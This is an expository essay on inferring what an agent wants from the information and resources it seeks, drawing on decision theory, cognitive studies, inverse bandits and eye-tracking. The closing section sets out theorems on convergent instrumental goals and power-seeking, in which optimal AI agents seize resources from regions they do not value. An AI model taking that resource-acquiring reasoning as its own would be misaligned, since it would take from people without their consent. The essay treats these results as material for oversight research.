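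Now suppose that giving the patient nothing is also an option, worth 0.8 to the doctor and 0 to the poisoner. The doctor will now give a drug only if at least 80% sure that it is safe. A test with 70% accuracy can't make the doctor that sure, so it is worthless to the doctor. The poisoner has no reason to choose the new option, so the test is still worth 0.2 to the poisoner.

| Accuracy of test | Value to either, if they must give a drug | Value to doctor, if nothing is an option | Value to poisoner, if nothing is an option |
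|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An observer can use the difference by offering the 70% test at a price of 0.1. Suppose both choose according to the exponential formula with β = 20, higher than before because the payoffs are now much smaller. The poisoner then buys the test 88% of the time and the doctor 12%, so a purchase favours "poisoner" by 7.4 to 1, or 2.9 bits.

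Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Making Information More Valuable* that adding a useful option makes all information at least as valuable as before if and only if the beliefs at which the new option is best all previously favored the same old option. In the paper's example, a doctor is treating a hand that may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture, and can at first only apply a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only if the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, meets this condition. Adding gentle exercises doesn't, because they replace the cast for some beliefs and doing nothing for others. A weak test that could have changed the doctor's choice between those two options is then worthless, because the doctor would prescribe exercises whatever the result.

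Other options would reverse the evidence about the poisoner. If the poisoner could be certain of doing harm by giving both drugs at once, a test would be useless to them. The doctor would still pay for a test with 90% accuracy, so buying one would be evidence of good intentions. Asymmetric options can therefore reveal whether an agent means to help or harm, but only if the observer knows what the options are.

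### Things the agent can't affect

The other limit in Whitmeyer's theorem is that an agent's choices of information can't reveal a payoff γ(θ) that it gets in state θ whatever it does, because an agent with utility *u*(*a*, θ) and one with utility *u*(*a*, θ) + γ(θ) place the same value on every experiment.

Suppose the miner loves the valley around the plot, and a mining company will destroy the valley if the plot holds ore, whatever the miner does. The miner would lose 1,000 if that happened. The miner's expected utility is now 2 − 500 without a survey and 5 − 500 with one, so the survey is still worth 3. The miner cares far more about the valley than about the profit from digging, but an observer who sees only the miner's enquiries can't learn this.

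Now suppose that the miner wins a seat on the local council and can keep the company out, at a cost of 100. Without a survey, the miner should pay, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 500. A survey would save the 100 whenever there was no ore, so its value rises from 3 to 53. Only the miner's power to act has changed, but an observer who saw the sudden interest in geology might conclude that the miner had acquired a new goal. If an agent has never asked about something, that is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't care, unless it could have acted on the answer.

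The theory covers only information that an agent uses to make decisions, but people also look up football results and read about distant galaxies. If an agent uses resources to learn about something that it apparently can't affect, then either it values the knowledge for its own sake or it has an option that the observer has missed.

### An agent with a second goal

The councillor has two separate decisions, one about digging and one about the company, and the survey's total value is the sum of its values for each. The same goes for someone who can dig at one end of a plot and plant at the other. If the payoffs add, this person values the ore survey at 3, the flood record at 2 and the dossier at 5.

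De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in a second, for every experiment and every prior, exactly when the first is equivalent to the second with an independent, parallel problem added. In the combined problem, the agent chooses one action for each part, and its utility is the sum of the two payoffs.

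One direction follows from Good's theorem, because free information can't have negative value in the added problem. For the other direction, De Lara uses a result from Whitmeyer's 2026 paper that if information is always worth at least as much in one problem as in another, the difference between their value functions is convex, which roughly means that it never bends downwards. Apart from some technicalities that De Lara deals with, every convex function of beliefs is the value function of some decision problem, so the difference is the value function of the problem to add.

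An agent that has an independent goal as well as an assigned task should therefore value every report at least as much as an agent with only the task would, and should value some reports more if information can help with the other goal at all. An observer who knew what each report was worth for the task could subtract that from the value the agent places on it. In the example, subtracting the miner's values of 3, 0 and 3 from the agent's values of 3, 2 and 5 leaves 0, 2 and 2, which are the farmer's values. The observer could then look for the borders of this remaining problem, but would face the same limits as before. For example, a hidden wish to help and a hidden wish to harm might leave the same remainder.

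An agent with the same goal can also show a surplus if the stakes rise or if it will face the same decision repeatedly. Whitmeyer shows that either change makes all information at least as valuable as before. In De Lara's terms, the added problem is a copy of the original, perhaps on a different scale. A miner with twice as much at stake would pay up to 6 for the ore survey, but still nothing for the flood record. A surplus on the flood record would therefore be better evidence of a different goal than a surplus on the survey.

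A second goal can also make an agent less interested in some information if both goals compete for the same resource. Suppose the chance of ore is 30%, and a survey will either raise it to 40% or lower it to 20%. The survey is worth 0.2 to a miner who will dig only if the chance rises. But if the miner could instead plant crops on the whole plot for an expected gain of 1, the survey would be worthless, because planting would be better whatever the result. De Lara observes that adding options to an existing decision, rather than adding a separate decision, has no systematic effect on the value of information.

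An agent that values all information more doesn't necessarily gather more of it, either. Whitmeyer considers agents that can choose any experiment, where more informative experiments cost more. If there are only two possible states, the agent that values information more gathers at least as much. With three or more, it may switch to an experiment that Blackwell's order doesn't rank against the old one, giving up detail on one question to get it on another. Counting an agent's enquiries is therefore a poor way to look for a second goal.

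An agent might instead be unsure which goal it will have. Suppose someone will become either a miner or a farmer, doesn't know which, and judges each report by its value in the worse case. The survey and the flood record each score 0, because each is useless in one of the two careers. A coin toss between them is worth 1.5 to a miner and 1 to a farmer, so it scores 1, and this person prefers it to either report. An agent with a single, fixed decision problem would never prefer the coin toss to both reports, because it values the toss at the average of their values. For example, the person who both digs and plants values the toss at 2.5 and would rather have the survey.

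*Revealed Convex Preference* shows that if a finite set of strict rankings of experiments respects Blackwell's order and fits an agent with convex preferences, it also fits a cautious agent that judges each experiment by its lowest value across some finite list of decision problems. Convex preferences mean that the agent never finds a mixture of two experiments worse than the worse of the two. Rankings that no single goal can explain may therefore still make sense for an agent that is hedging between several goals.

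### Testing whether any goal fits

Often an observer can't see which experiment an agent chose. A radiologist may study one scan closely and glance at another, but the hospital records only the diagnosis and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. In 2015 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test for such data. It checks whether the agent could be choosing how closely to attend, given that attention takes time or effort, and then making the best decision it can with what it has learned.

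Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) set out a version in which the observer knows the agent's payoffs but not what attention costs it. The agent faces several decision problems with different payoffs, and the data must meet two conditions. One is "no improving action switches". Over all the occasions when the agent took a particular action, no other action would have done better on average. The other is "no improving attention cycles", which means that the agent could not have raised its total payoff by using the attention it gave to one problem on another, and so on round a cycle. For two problems, this requires

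$$R_1(B_1) + R_2(B_2) \ge R_1(B_2) + R_2(B_1)$$

where *R*<sub>1</sub>(*B*<sub>2</sub>) is the best expected payoff in problem 1 with the kind of attention that the agent gave to problem 2. The cost of attention doesn't appear because swapping leaves the total cost the same. If a swap would have raised the total payoff, the agent should have made it, however much attention costs.

Suppose a gambler guesses which of two equally likely states is true. A correct guess wins 1 in the first game and 10 in the second. If the gambler is right 90% of the time in the first game and 60% in the second, the expected payoffs add up to 0.9 + 6 = 6.9. Swapping the two levels of attention would give 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, so no cost of attention can explain the behaviour. Such a cost can explain the behaviour of a gambler who is right 60% of the time in the first game and 90% in the second, and the observer can put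 limits on it. The extra attention must cost at least 0.3, or the gambler would have used it in the first game too, and at most 3, or it wouldn't have been worth using in the second.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy prove that the condition on attention is a special case of a much older economic test of whether a consumer's purchases at various prices fit any utility function. Kinds of attention replace baskets of goods, and Blackwell's order replaces having more of everything. The older test is more lenient because it lets the exchange rate between payoffs and attention differ from one problem to the next. The gambler who failed would pass the older test, on the assumption that each unit of winnings counted at least ten times as much in the first game as in the second.

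*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter test than Caplin and Dean's for agents with a limited capacity to learn. Any data that meet its single condition also meet both of theirs, but some data that meet both of theirs fail the new one.

The test also works for agents that collect evidence piece by piece and decide when to stop. Krishnamurthy (2025) shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that the observer doesn't need to know what such an agent saw or when it stopped, because a series of observations followed by a decision is equivalent to one large experiment. The agent's final decisions are enough to give a range for how much it minds each kind of mistake. In a similar analysis of an agent searching for a hidden object, the observer knows where the object was and how often, on average, the agent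 looked in each place. From this the observer can estimate how much the agent minds searching one place compared with another.

Passing the test reveals little about an agent's goals if the observer doesn't already know its payoffs. Krishnamurthy points out that when both the utility and the cost of attention are unknown, an agent with constant utility and no attention cost fits any data, because it has no reason to prefer one behavior to another. The gambler who failed the test would pass if the payoffs were unknown, because the gambler might care more about the first game. Even with two states, two actions and two problems, the test has ten unknown numbers and only six inequalities. With a single problem, the condition on attention always holds.

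Krishnamurthy excludes the agent that cares about nothing by requiring the data to meet each inequality by some minimum margin. Many other utilities usually still fit the data. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) applies the test to AI agents built on language models and describes two ways to pick a single utility. One picks the utility that meets the inequalities by the widest margin, and the other picks the one with the fewest non-zero values. These rules are useful if a researcher needs one answer, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that answer to the others.

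## Separating what an agent wants from what it knows and what looking costs

An agent that doesn't look something up may not care about the answer, may already know it, or may find that looking takes too much effort. An observer who considers only one of these explanations can badly misjudge what the agent wants.

Suppose an ore survey costs 1 and the new owner of a plot doesn't buy it. The observer thinks three kinds of owner are equally likely: a farmer, a miner who doesn't know whether there is ore, and a miner who has already had the ground tested. The survey is worth 3 to the uninformed miner and nothing to the other two. If owners choose by the exponential formula with β = 1, the uninformed miner would refuse the survey 12% of the time and each of the others 73% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the owner is a miner of either kind falls from 67% to 54%. An observer who forgot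 that a miner might already know the answer would put that chance at 25%. If the survey cost 6, a refusal would reveal almost nothing about the owner's goals, because even the uninformed miner would refuse 95% of the time.

The remedy is to infer everything at once. Write *d* for what the agent wants, *b* for what it believes, *c* for what looking costs it and *a* for what it does. Then

$$P(d,b,c \mid a) \propto P(a \mid d,b,c)\,P(d,b,c)$$

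The observer scores every combination of desire, belief and cost by how well it predicts the behaviour, then adds up the scores of the combinations that share a desire. Some combinations will always tie, like Whitmeyer's hopeful and pessimistic miners, who value every ore report equally. But a longer record of behaviour often breaks other ties. For example, an owner who skips the survey and then digs is almost certainly a miner.

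### The student and the food trucks

People make joint inferences like this easily. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues studied them in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), using animations of a hungry student. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office door, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

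People who watched the animation judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears in it. A simpler rule, that people want whatever they walk towards, could not produce this answer.

The study's model breaks the inference into steps:

$$P(B,D,V,S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1 \mid V,B_0)\;P(V \mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

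Read from the right, the equation starts with the observer's prior over the student's initial beliefs *B*<sub>0</sub>, his desires *D* and the situation *S*. The situation determines what the student can see, *V*, from where he stands. He updates his beliefs to *B*<sub>1</sub> by Bayes' rule and then picks an action *A*, usually the one with the highest expected utility. Each step he takes slightly lowers his utility. To infer the student's desires and beliefs, the observer runs this model for many combinations of the two and compares the results with the student's actual path.

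The detour is informative because walking takes effort. Suppose that effort lowers the student's utility by 1. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the Mexican truck is behind the building, the detour is worthwhile only if he would get at least 2 more utility from Mexican food than from Korean. If he thinks the chance is 10%, the difference must be at least 10. The detour alone doesn't reveal whether he mildly prefers Mexican food and is confident the truck is there, or strongly prefers it and thinks the truck is unlikely to be there. It does show that Korean food isn't his favorite. His return shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese by enough to justify the walk back.

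In the first experiment, 16 people from a subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, another assumed that walking took him no effort, and the third used only his movement towards or away from each spot.

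In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only the walker's path. They knew how the walker ranked three food carts and had to work out where each cart was. The two preferred carts might also be closed. This reverses the usual problem, because the observer uses known desires to learn about the world.

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs | Correlation with judgements of cart locations |
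|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows where the food is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

In the second row of the table, the observer overestimates the agent's knowledge. A student who knew that the Mexican truck was away would never have walked round the building to look for it, so the observer has to treat the detour as a blunder or as a sign of interest in the Lebanese truck. Leaving out false beliefs therefore makes inferences about desires less accurate too. Leaving out the effort of walking has a similar effect, since a student who could walk without effort might look behind the building whatever he wanted for lunch.

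The students in the animations are invented and have no real desires, so these correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, not whether those judgements are right. Baker and colleagues suggest that the judgements may well be accurate for simple tasks such as walking to food, which people plan efficiently. They add that people may also assume others are acting rationally in settings where others plan badly. The researchers left out five scenarios that no rational walker would have produced, so the experiment doesn't test how people interpret irrational paths.

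The model doesn't include curiosity, so the student looks behind the building only because he might eat there. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, tested a similar assumption about real behaviour, using a task in which some sources of information were more likely than others to lead to rewards. In the preliminary results, a model in which people estimate what information is worth predicted participants' choices better than models in which people seek information for its own sake. If that holds more widely, an observer can usually treat a search for information as evidence of a goal beyond the information itself.

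Even infants may understand that an agent can take a detour to find something out. In *Infants' interpretation of information-seeking actions*, Varga, Csibra and Kovács showed 24 infants aged 14 months an animated red ball that always went to a toy duck instead of a blue object. The duck and the blue object then jumped into two boxes, and the ball climbed a ladder to a platform where it could see which box held which. In one version, the ball had already seen both clearly as they jumped. In the other, it had seen only parts of them that looked identical, so it had a reason to climb. The infants looked at the final frame for an average of 18.2 seconds when the climb was pointless and 13.1 seconds when it was useful. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. They expected the infants' pupils to show the same effect, but pupil size did not differ significantly. The researchers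 were still working to rule out other explanations.

### The explorer and the map

In the food-truck experiments, participants mainly judged desires and the state of the world. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, held the desire fixed and asked about knowledge. Forty adults saw an explorer either fetch a map or start hunting for an island's treasure without one. They then judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much information the explorer thought the map contained.

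Neither answer follows directly from whether the explorer takes the map. As Aboody and Jara-Ettinger point out, ignorant people often ignore information that is too hard to get, and knowledgeable people often check what they already know when checking is easy. To see how much the effort matters, suppose the map is worth 4 to an ignorant explorer and 0.5 to a knowledgeable one, who would use it only to double-check, and that both choose by the exponential formula with β = 1.

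| Cost of fetching the map | Fetching it favours "ignorant" by | Leaving it favours "knowledgeable" by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.8 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 6 | 29 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

An explorer reveals a lot by leaving a nearby map or by climbing a mountain to get one, and little by taking the nearby map or leaving the one on the mountain. An explorer may also leave a nearby map because it looks worthless, so the participants had to judge both things at once. Their judgements correlated at 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.93) with a model in which explorers weigh what they expect to learn against the effort of getting the map.

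The participants could see how far away the map was, but observers of real agents often have to guess the cost of looking. A wrong guess can make them treat weak evidence as strong, or strong evidence as weak. Suppose an observer thinks that fetching a map costs 0.2, but it costs an injured explorer 6. When the explorer leaves the map, the observer will multiply the odds that the explorer is knowledgeable by 19 instead of 1.1.

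### Watching a learner try things out

An agent may not know how much it will like each of its options. For example, a newcomer to a city tries several restaurants, returns to some, and settles on a favourite. Each visit might mean that the newcomer likes the restaurant or that they are still finding out whether they do.

The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options. Each pick gives a random reward, and the average reward differs between options. The learner tries to maximise its total reward over *T* picks. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) study the "inverse bandit" problem, in which an observer sees the learner's picks but not the rewards, and tries to estimate each option's average reward. Adding the same amount to every option's reward wouldn't change the learner's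 behaviour, so the observer is told the average reward of the best option, but not which option it is.

An agent that already knows its options gives poor evidence about what it wants. It picks the best one every time, which shows that the others are worse but not by how much. Somebody who orders the same dish at every meal might like their second choice almost as much or might hate it.

A learner who is still exploring reveals more, because it takes longer to reject a slightly worse option than a terrible one. One common rule for learners, known as the upper confidence bound, gives each option a score and picks the option with the highest:

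$$\text{score}_i = \bar{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_i}}$$

Here μ̄<sub>i</sub> is the average reward from option *i* so far, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the learner has tried it. The first term measures how good the option seems. The second is a bonus for unfamiliarity that shrinks each time the learner tries the option. The learner's picks therefore mostly reflect its ignorance at first, then increasingly reflect what it likes.

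The observer can run this rule backwards. Picking an option usually lowers its score until another overtakes it, so the scores stay close together. If the observer treats the scores as equal, the gap between option *i* and the best option, which the learner has tried *n*\* times, is roughly

$$\Delta_i \approx \sqrt{2\ln T}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_*}}\right)$$

An observer can estimate the size of a learner's preference from its list of choices alone. Suppose the learner chooses between two options 10,000 times. If it picks the worse option 400 times, the gap in value between the options is about 0.17, and if it picks the worse option 1,600 times, the gap is about 0.06.

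Such an estimate can't be much more accurate than the learner's own. An average of 400 rewards that are each 0 or 1 is typically off by about 0.025, and the learner's behaviour depends on that average, not on the true value. Guo and colleagues turn this into a general limit. For rewards of 0 or 1 with averages between 0.25 and 0.75, they prove that

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{\mu}_i - \mu_i| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16}\min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}}\right)$$

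for every option *i* except the best one. The left side is the observer's average error in estimating the option's value, on the harder of two problems. One is the problem the learner actually faces and the other is similar enough to be hard to distinguish from it. If the learner is expected to try an option 100 times, the error on one of the two problems must average at least 0.006, and with 10,000 expected tries the limit falls to 0.0006. It applies to every method of estimation, even if the observer knows exactly how the learner works. Seeing the rewards wouldn't remove it either, because the limit comes from how little a few tries can reveal about an option.

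An exploring learner gives up some reward each time it tries a worse option. Researchers call the total loss regret. With two options, the smallest possible error in inferring the learner's preferences is inversely proportional to the square root of its regret, so those preferences are harder to infer when regret is low.

A learner that explores on a fixed schedule can reveal almost nothing, even if it explores a great deal. Suppose it picks at random for 10,000 rounds out of a million, then commits to whichever option did best. Its random picks would be the same whatever the rewards were, and its final choice shows only which option did best. An observer can't tell whether the runner-up was nearly as good or far worse. Guo and colleagues conclude that useful estimates of the rewards are possible only if the learner's exploration responds to what it finds. An observer who could watch many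 such learners face the same options would do a little better, because the learners would commit to the wrong option more often if the options were close in value.

They develop estimators for learners that use the upper confidence bound and for learners that drop each option once it falls clearly behind. In both cases, the error shrinks with more tries as fast as the general limit allows. They support these results with simulations, some based on data about battery charging and gene expression.

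The estimators rely on knowing the learner's rule. An observer who knew only that the learner was efficient might still expect the number of tries of a worse option to be proportional to ln *T*/Δ², as it is for many good rules, and use that to estimate the gap. But the constant of proportionality varies between rules and between options, and Guo and colleagues show that the resulting error doesn't shrink however long the observer watches. Suppose the learner in the two-option case gives unfamiliar options only half the usual bonus. If it tries the worse option 400 times out of 10,000, the true gap is about 0.09, but an observer who assumes the full bonus will keep estimating 0.17, mistaking a lack of curiosity for a stronger preference. Even without knowing the rule, an observer can usually rank the options by how often the learner picks them.

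### When to stop asking

Many enquiries end in a decision, as when a doctor orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) sets out a way to infer a decision-maker's priorities from which enquiries they make, when they stop and what they decide.

Their model gives the decision maker three concerns. Simplified a little, the total loss in one case is

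$$\ell = \eta_a\,\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong decision}] + \eta_b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{too late}] + \sum_t \eta_{c,\lambda_t}\,c_{\lambda_t}$$

where **1**[...] is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, λ<sub>t</sub> is the test ordered at step *t*, and *c* is its price. The weights η say how much the decision maker cares about being right, being in time and saving money. They can differ between diseases and between tests, so a doctor might mind missing a fatal disease more than missing a harmless one. "Too late" means that something, such as a complication, ends the process before a decision. The risk of this can depend on both the disease and the test, since the most informative tests are often the most invasive.

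The forward problem is to find the best testing strategy for given weights, and the inverse problem is to find the weights that best explain an observed strategy.

When an agent stops gathering information can reveal its priorities. For example, a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and a test identifies the disease correctly 75% of the time. The doctor can repeat the test as often as necessary with independent results, and delay carries no risk. The best strategy is to keep testing until the results for one disease outnumber the results for the other by a certain amount. That amount depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with the cost of one test.

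| Doctor stops when one disease leads by | Certainty at that point | A wrong diagnosis is as bad as paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 result | 75% | 4 to 15 tests |
| 2 results | 90% | 15 to 37 tests |
| 3 results | 96% | 37 to 95 tests |

An observer who sees the doctor stop at a lead of two can therefore set a lower and an upper limit on how much the doctor minds being wrong. As with Whitmeyer's rankings, the doctor's behaviour reveals only the ratio between the weights.

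These limits assume that the doctor knows how accurate the test is. If the doctor wrongly thinks it is right only 60% of the time, stopping at a lead of two implies that the doctor considers a wrong diagnosis as bad as 31 to 54 tests. An observer who sees only how many tests the doctor ordered, and assumes the doctor knows the true accuracy, would infer 15 to 37 tests. The observer would underestimate how much the doctor cares about a correct diagnosis, because the doctor ordered the tests despite thinking each one was weak evidence.

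Time pressure also complicates the inference. A doctor who stops testing early may care little about mistakes, want to save money, or fear that the patient will get worse. Watching the same doctor with different patients can help separate these reasons. The reason is probably time pressure if the doctor stops early only when the disease progresses quickly, and money if it happens only when tests are expensive. Jarrett and van der Schaar also mention evidence that financial incentives distort which tests doctors prescribe. A doctor who earns a fee for each test might order as many as one who is anxious to be right, so a long series of tests is weak evidence of concern for the patient unless the observer knows about the fees.

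The method assumes we already know how common each disease is, how accurate each test is and how likely each test is to lead to complications. Jarrett and van der Schaar use Bayes' rule as a compact way to describe what doctors do, and don't claim that real doctors follow it exactly. The weights therefore summarise behaviour. If two hospitals have different weights, their doctors may have different priorities, or the same priorities but different beliefs about the tests.

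### Learning from labelled examples

The food-truck model, the inverse bandit estimators and inverse active sensing all require the observer to know roughly how the agent learns or plans. Another approach is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known and train a program to recognise how behaviour differs with the goal. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with eye movements. A glance takes almost no time or effort and the experimenter assigns the task, which removes much of the uncertainty about how hard it is to look and what the person wants.

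The idea goes back to Alfred Yarbus, who showed one person the same painting seven times, for three minutes each time. The painting, by Ilya Repin, shows a Russian revolutionary arriving home unexpectedly from exile. Yarbus gave the viewer tasks such as estimating the people's ages, remembering their clothes, and guessing how long the man had been away. The path of the viewer's gaze changed strikingly with the task. Yarbus's book describing the experiment, published in English in 1967, became one of the most cited works in the study of vision.

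It is easier to show that a task affects where people look than to infer the task from their eye movements. Greene, Liu and Wolfe tried to infer it in 2012. According to Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015), participants looked at photographs to memorise them, guess the decade, judge how well the people pictured knew each other, or judge how wealthy those people were. A program could identify the photograph and the viewer from the eye movements, but not the task. Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*, list its accuracy at identifying the task as 25.9%, against 25% for guessing.

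Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same data with a different classifier and reached 34.1% accuracy. They also recorded 21 people looking at 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, to answer Yarbus's seven questions. Their program identified the question 24.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Both results were very unlikely to be chance, but the program was still wrong most of the time. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark, using a model of the order in which people look at things, reached 59.6% on Greene's four tasks.

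In the largest replication of Yarbus's experiment, Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026, *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*) recorded 144 people viewing the painting with all seven tasks. They divided the painting into seven areas, such as the returning man, the children and the furniture. A simple classifier identified the task in 51.7% of cases from the share of time spent on each area, and in 54.4% from the number of seconds.

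These accuracies are hard to compare directly because the number of tasks differs. Fano's inequality puts them on one scale, measured in bits. If all the tasks are equally likely, it gives the minimum average number of bits about the task that the eye movements must contain for a program to reach a given accuracy.

| Study | Tasks | Chance | Accuracy | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | 4 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.00 bits |
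| Borji and Itti, same data | 4 | 25% | 34.1% | 0.03 bits |
| Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | 4 | 25% | 59.6% | 0.39 bits |
| Borji and Itti, Yarbus's questions | 7 | 14.3% | 24.2% | 0.05 bits |
| Fačevicová and colleagues, shares of time | 7 | 14.3% | 51.7% | 0.56 bits |
| Fačevicová and colleagues, seconds | 7 | 14.3% | 54.4% | 0.63 bits |

Identifying one of seven equally likely tasks with certainty takes 2.8 bits, far more than even the best of these results. But the figures in the last column are minimums, because a program can miss information that the eye movements contain. Greene's program failed to identify the task, but later work on the same four tasks found some information about it in the eye movements. Cole and colleagues note that Greene's program relied on summary measures, such as the number of times the eye came to rest and how long it stayed. Such measures can discard the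 details that distinguish one task from another.

Fačevicová and colleagues had an easier problem than Borji and Itti in one respect, because everyone looked at the same painting and the program could learn which parts mattered for each question. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so some of the differences between tasks may come from familiarity with the painting. For example, viewers generally spent less time on the last task, and a program that counts seconds could use that to identify it.

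The program's mistakes fit the idea that tasks are hard to tell apart when they require the same information. Working from how viewers divided their looking time, it often confused remembering people's clothes with estimating their ages, since both tasks require looking at the people. It was good at recognizing when viewers were estimating how long the man had been away, a task in which they spent more than half their time looking at him.

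People also have habits of looking that are unrelated to the task. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, a program correctly identified which person was watching the traffic 31% of the time, against a baseline of 9%. When it was used to identify which of two judgements the person was making about the vehicles, it beat the baseline for only 2 of the 14 people.

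Reading gives much clearer results. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Hadar and Berzak, 2024) used recordings of 360 adults reading newspaper articles. Half saw a question before each paragraph and read to find the answer, and the other half read for general understanding. From one paragraph, the best single program identified the reader's goal correctly 90.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That accuracy requires at least 0.54 bits of information about the goal. Reading speed alone gave 59%, and the best program without access to the text gave 67%, so most of the evidence came from how a reader's gaze related to the words.

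A program trained on examples can still learn to recognise readers instead of their goals. Each person in that study either had a question for every paragraph or never had one, so a program that recognised a reader from earlier paragraphs could give the right answer. This may be why one of the weaker programs scored 71% on new paragraphs from familiar readers but only 62% on familiar paragraphs from new readers. The best program still scored 88% when both the reader and the paragraph were new, so it can't have depended on recognising people.

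Knowing what someone is looking for is more useful than knowing only that they are looking. In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) used the eye movements of readers who had seen a question to try to identify that question. Each paragraph had three possible questions. Two depended on the same passage, which averaged about 32 words, and the third depended on a different one. Their programs had considerable success in picking the right question from a list, and made some progress in writing it out without one.

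The design separates an easy version of the problem from a hard one. If two questions have their answers in different passages, a program can do well at telling which question a reader has by detecting where the reader slows down. Picking one of the three questions at random gives the right passage five times in nine, because two of them share a passage. If both questions depend on the same passage, random guessing is right half the time and knowing where the reader slowed down is little help, so the program has to find a difference in how people with different questions read the same words.

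## All-purpose resources, specific resources and how they are acquired

Resources, like information, vary in how many goals they serve. Money, energy and computing power are all-purpose resources, which help with nearly any goal. A kiln is a specific resource, which helps with few. An observer learns more about an agent's goals from seeing it buy a kiln than from seeing it earn money, and how much more depends on how many goals would lead it to do each. Several theorems about AI systems are relevant to this comparison. Researchers proved them to predict what agents with unknown goals will do, but an observer can also use them in reverse, to infer an agent's goals from what it does.

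### Taking whatever pays for itself

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. An agent distributes its resources among the regions, and the resources in each region determine what the agent can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows the plan with the highest utility.

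Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns all the resources it uses. Building solar panels, for example, takes energy, but the panels eventually produce more than that. They prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, can get resources from it by a cheap lunch, and could use those resources to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, as long as it would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in the region.

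This lets an observer measure restraint. If a machine could gain 5 by felling a forest but leaves it standing, the standing forest must be worth at least 5 to the machine. The observer doesn't learn why, since the machine might want to protect the birds or need the trees as cover.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and flipping a bit costs one. The agent wants 1s, and cares about some regions more than others. It burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. It also alters the regions it does care about, flipping or burning almost every 0.

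What this agent spends its energy on shows what it wants, but what it burns to get that energy can be misleading. Suppose only three bits are left, a 1 in region A and a 0 in each of regions B and C, and the agent cares most about B, then C, then A. A 0 is worth nothing as it stands, so the agent's best plan is to burn the 0 in C and use the energy to turn the 0 in B into a 1. An observer who saw it burn the bit in C and leave the one in A might wrongly conclude that it cared more about A than C.

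The theorems assume that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and that the agent always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the second assumption makes the agent more or less omniscient. A real machine might leave a forest standing because it hasn't noticed that timber is useful.

### Counting possible futures

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 that doesn't mention resources at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model before criticising it. An agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how much reward the agent could expect to collect after leaving it, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to care about:

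$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) is the most the agent can collect from then on, including *R*(*s*). The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite.

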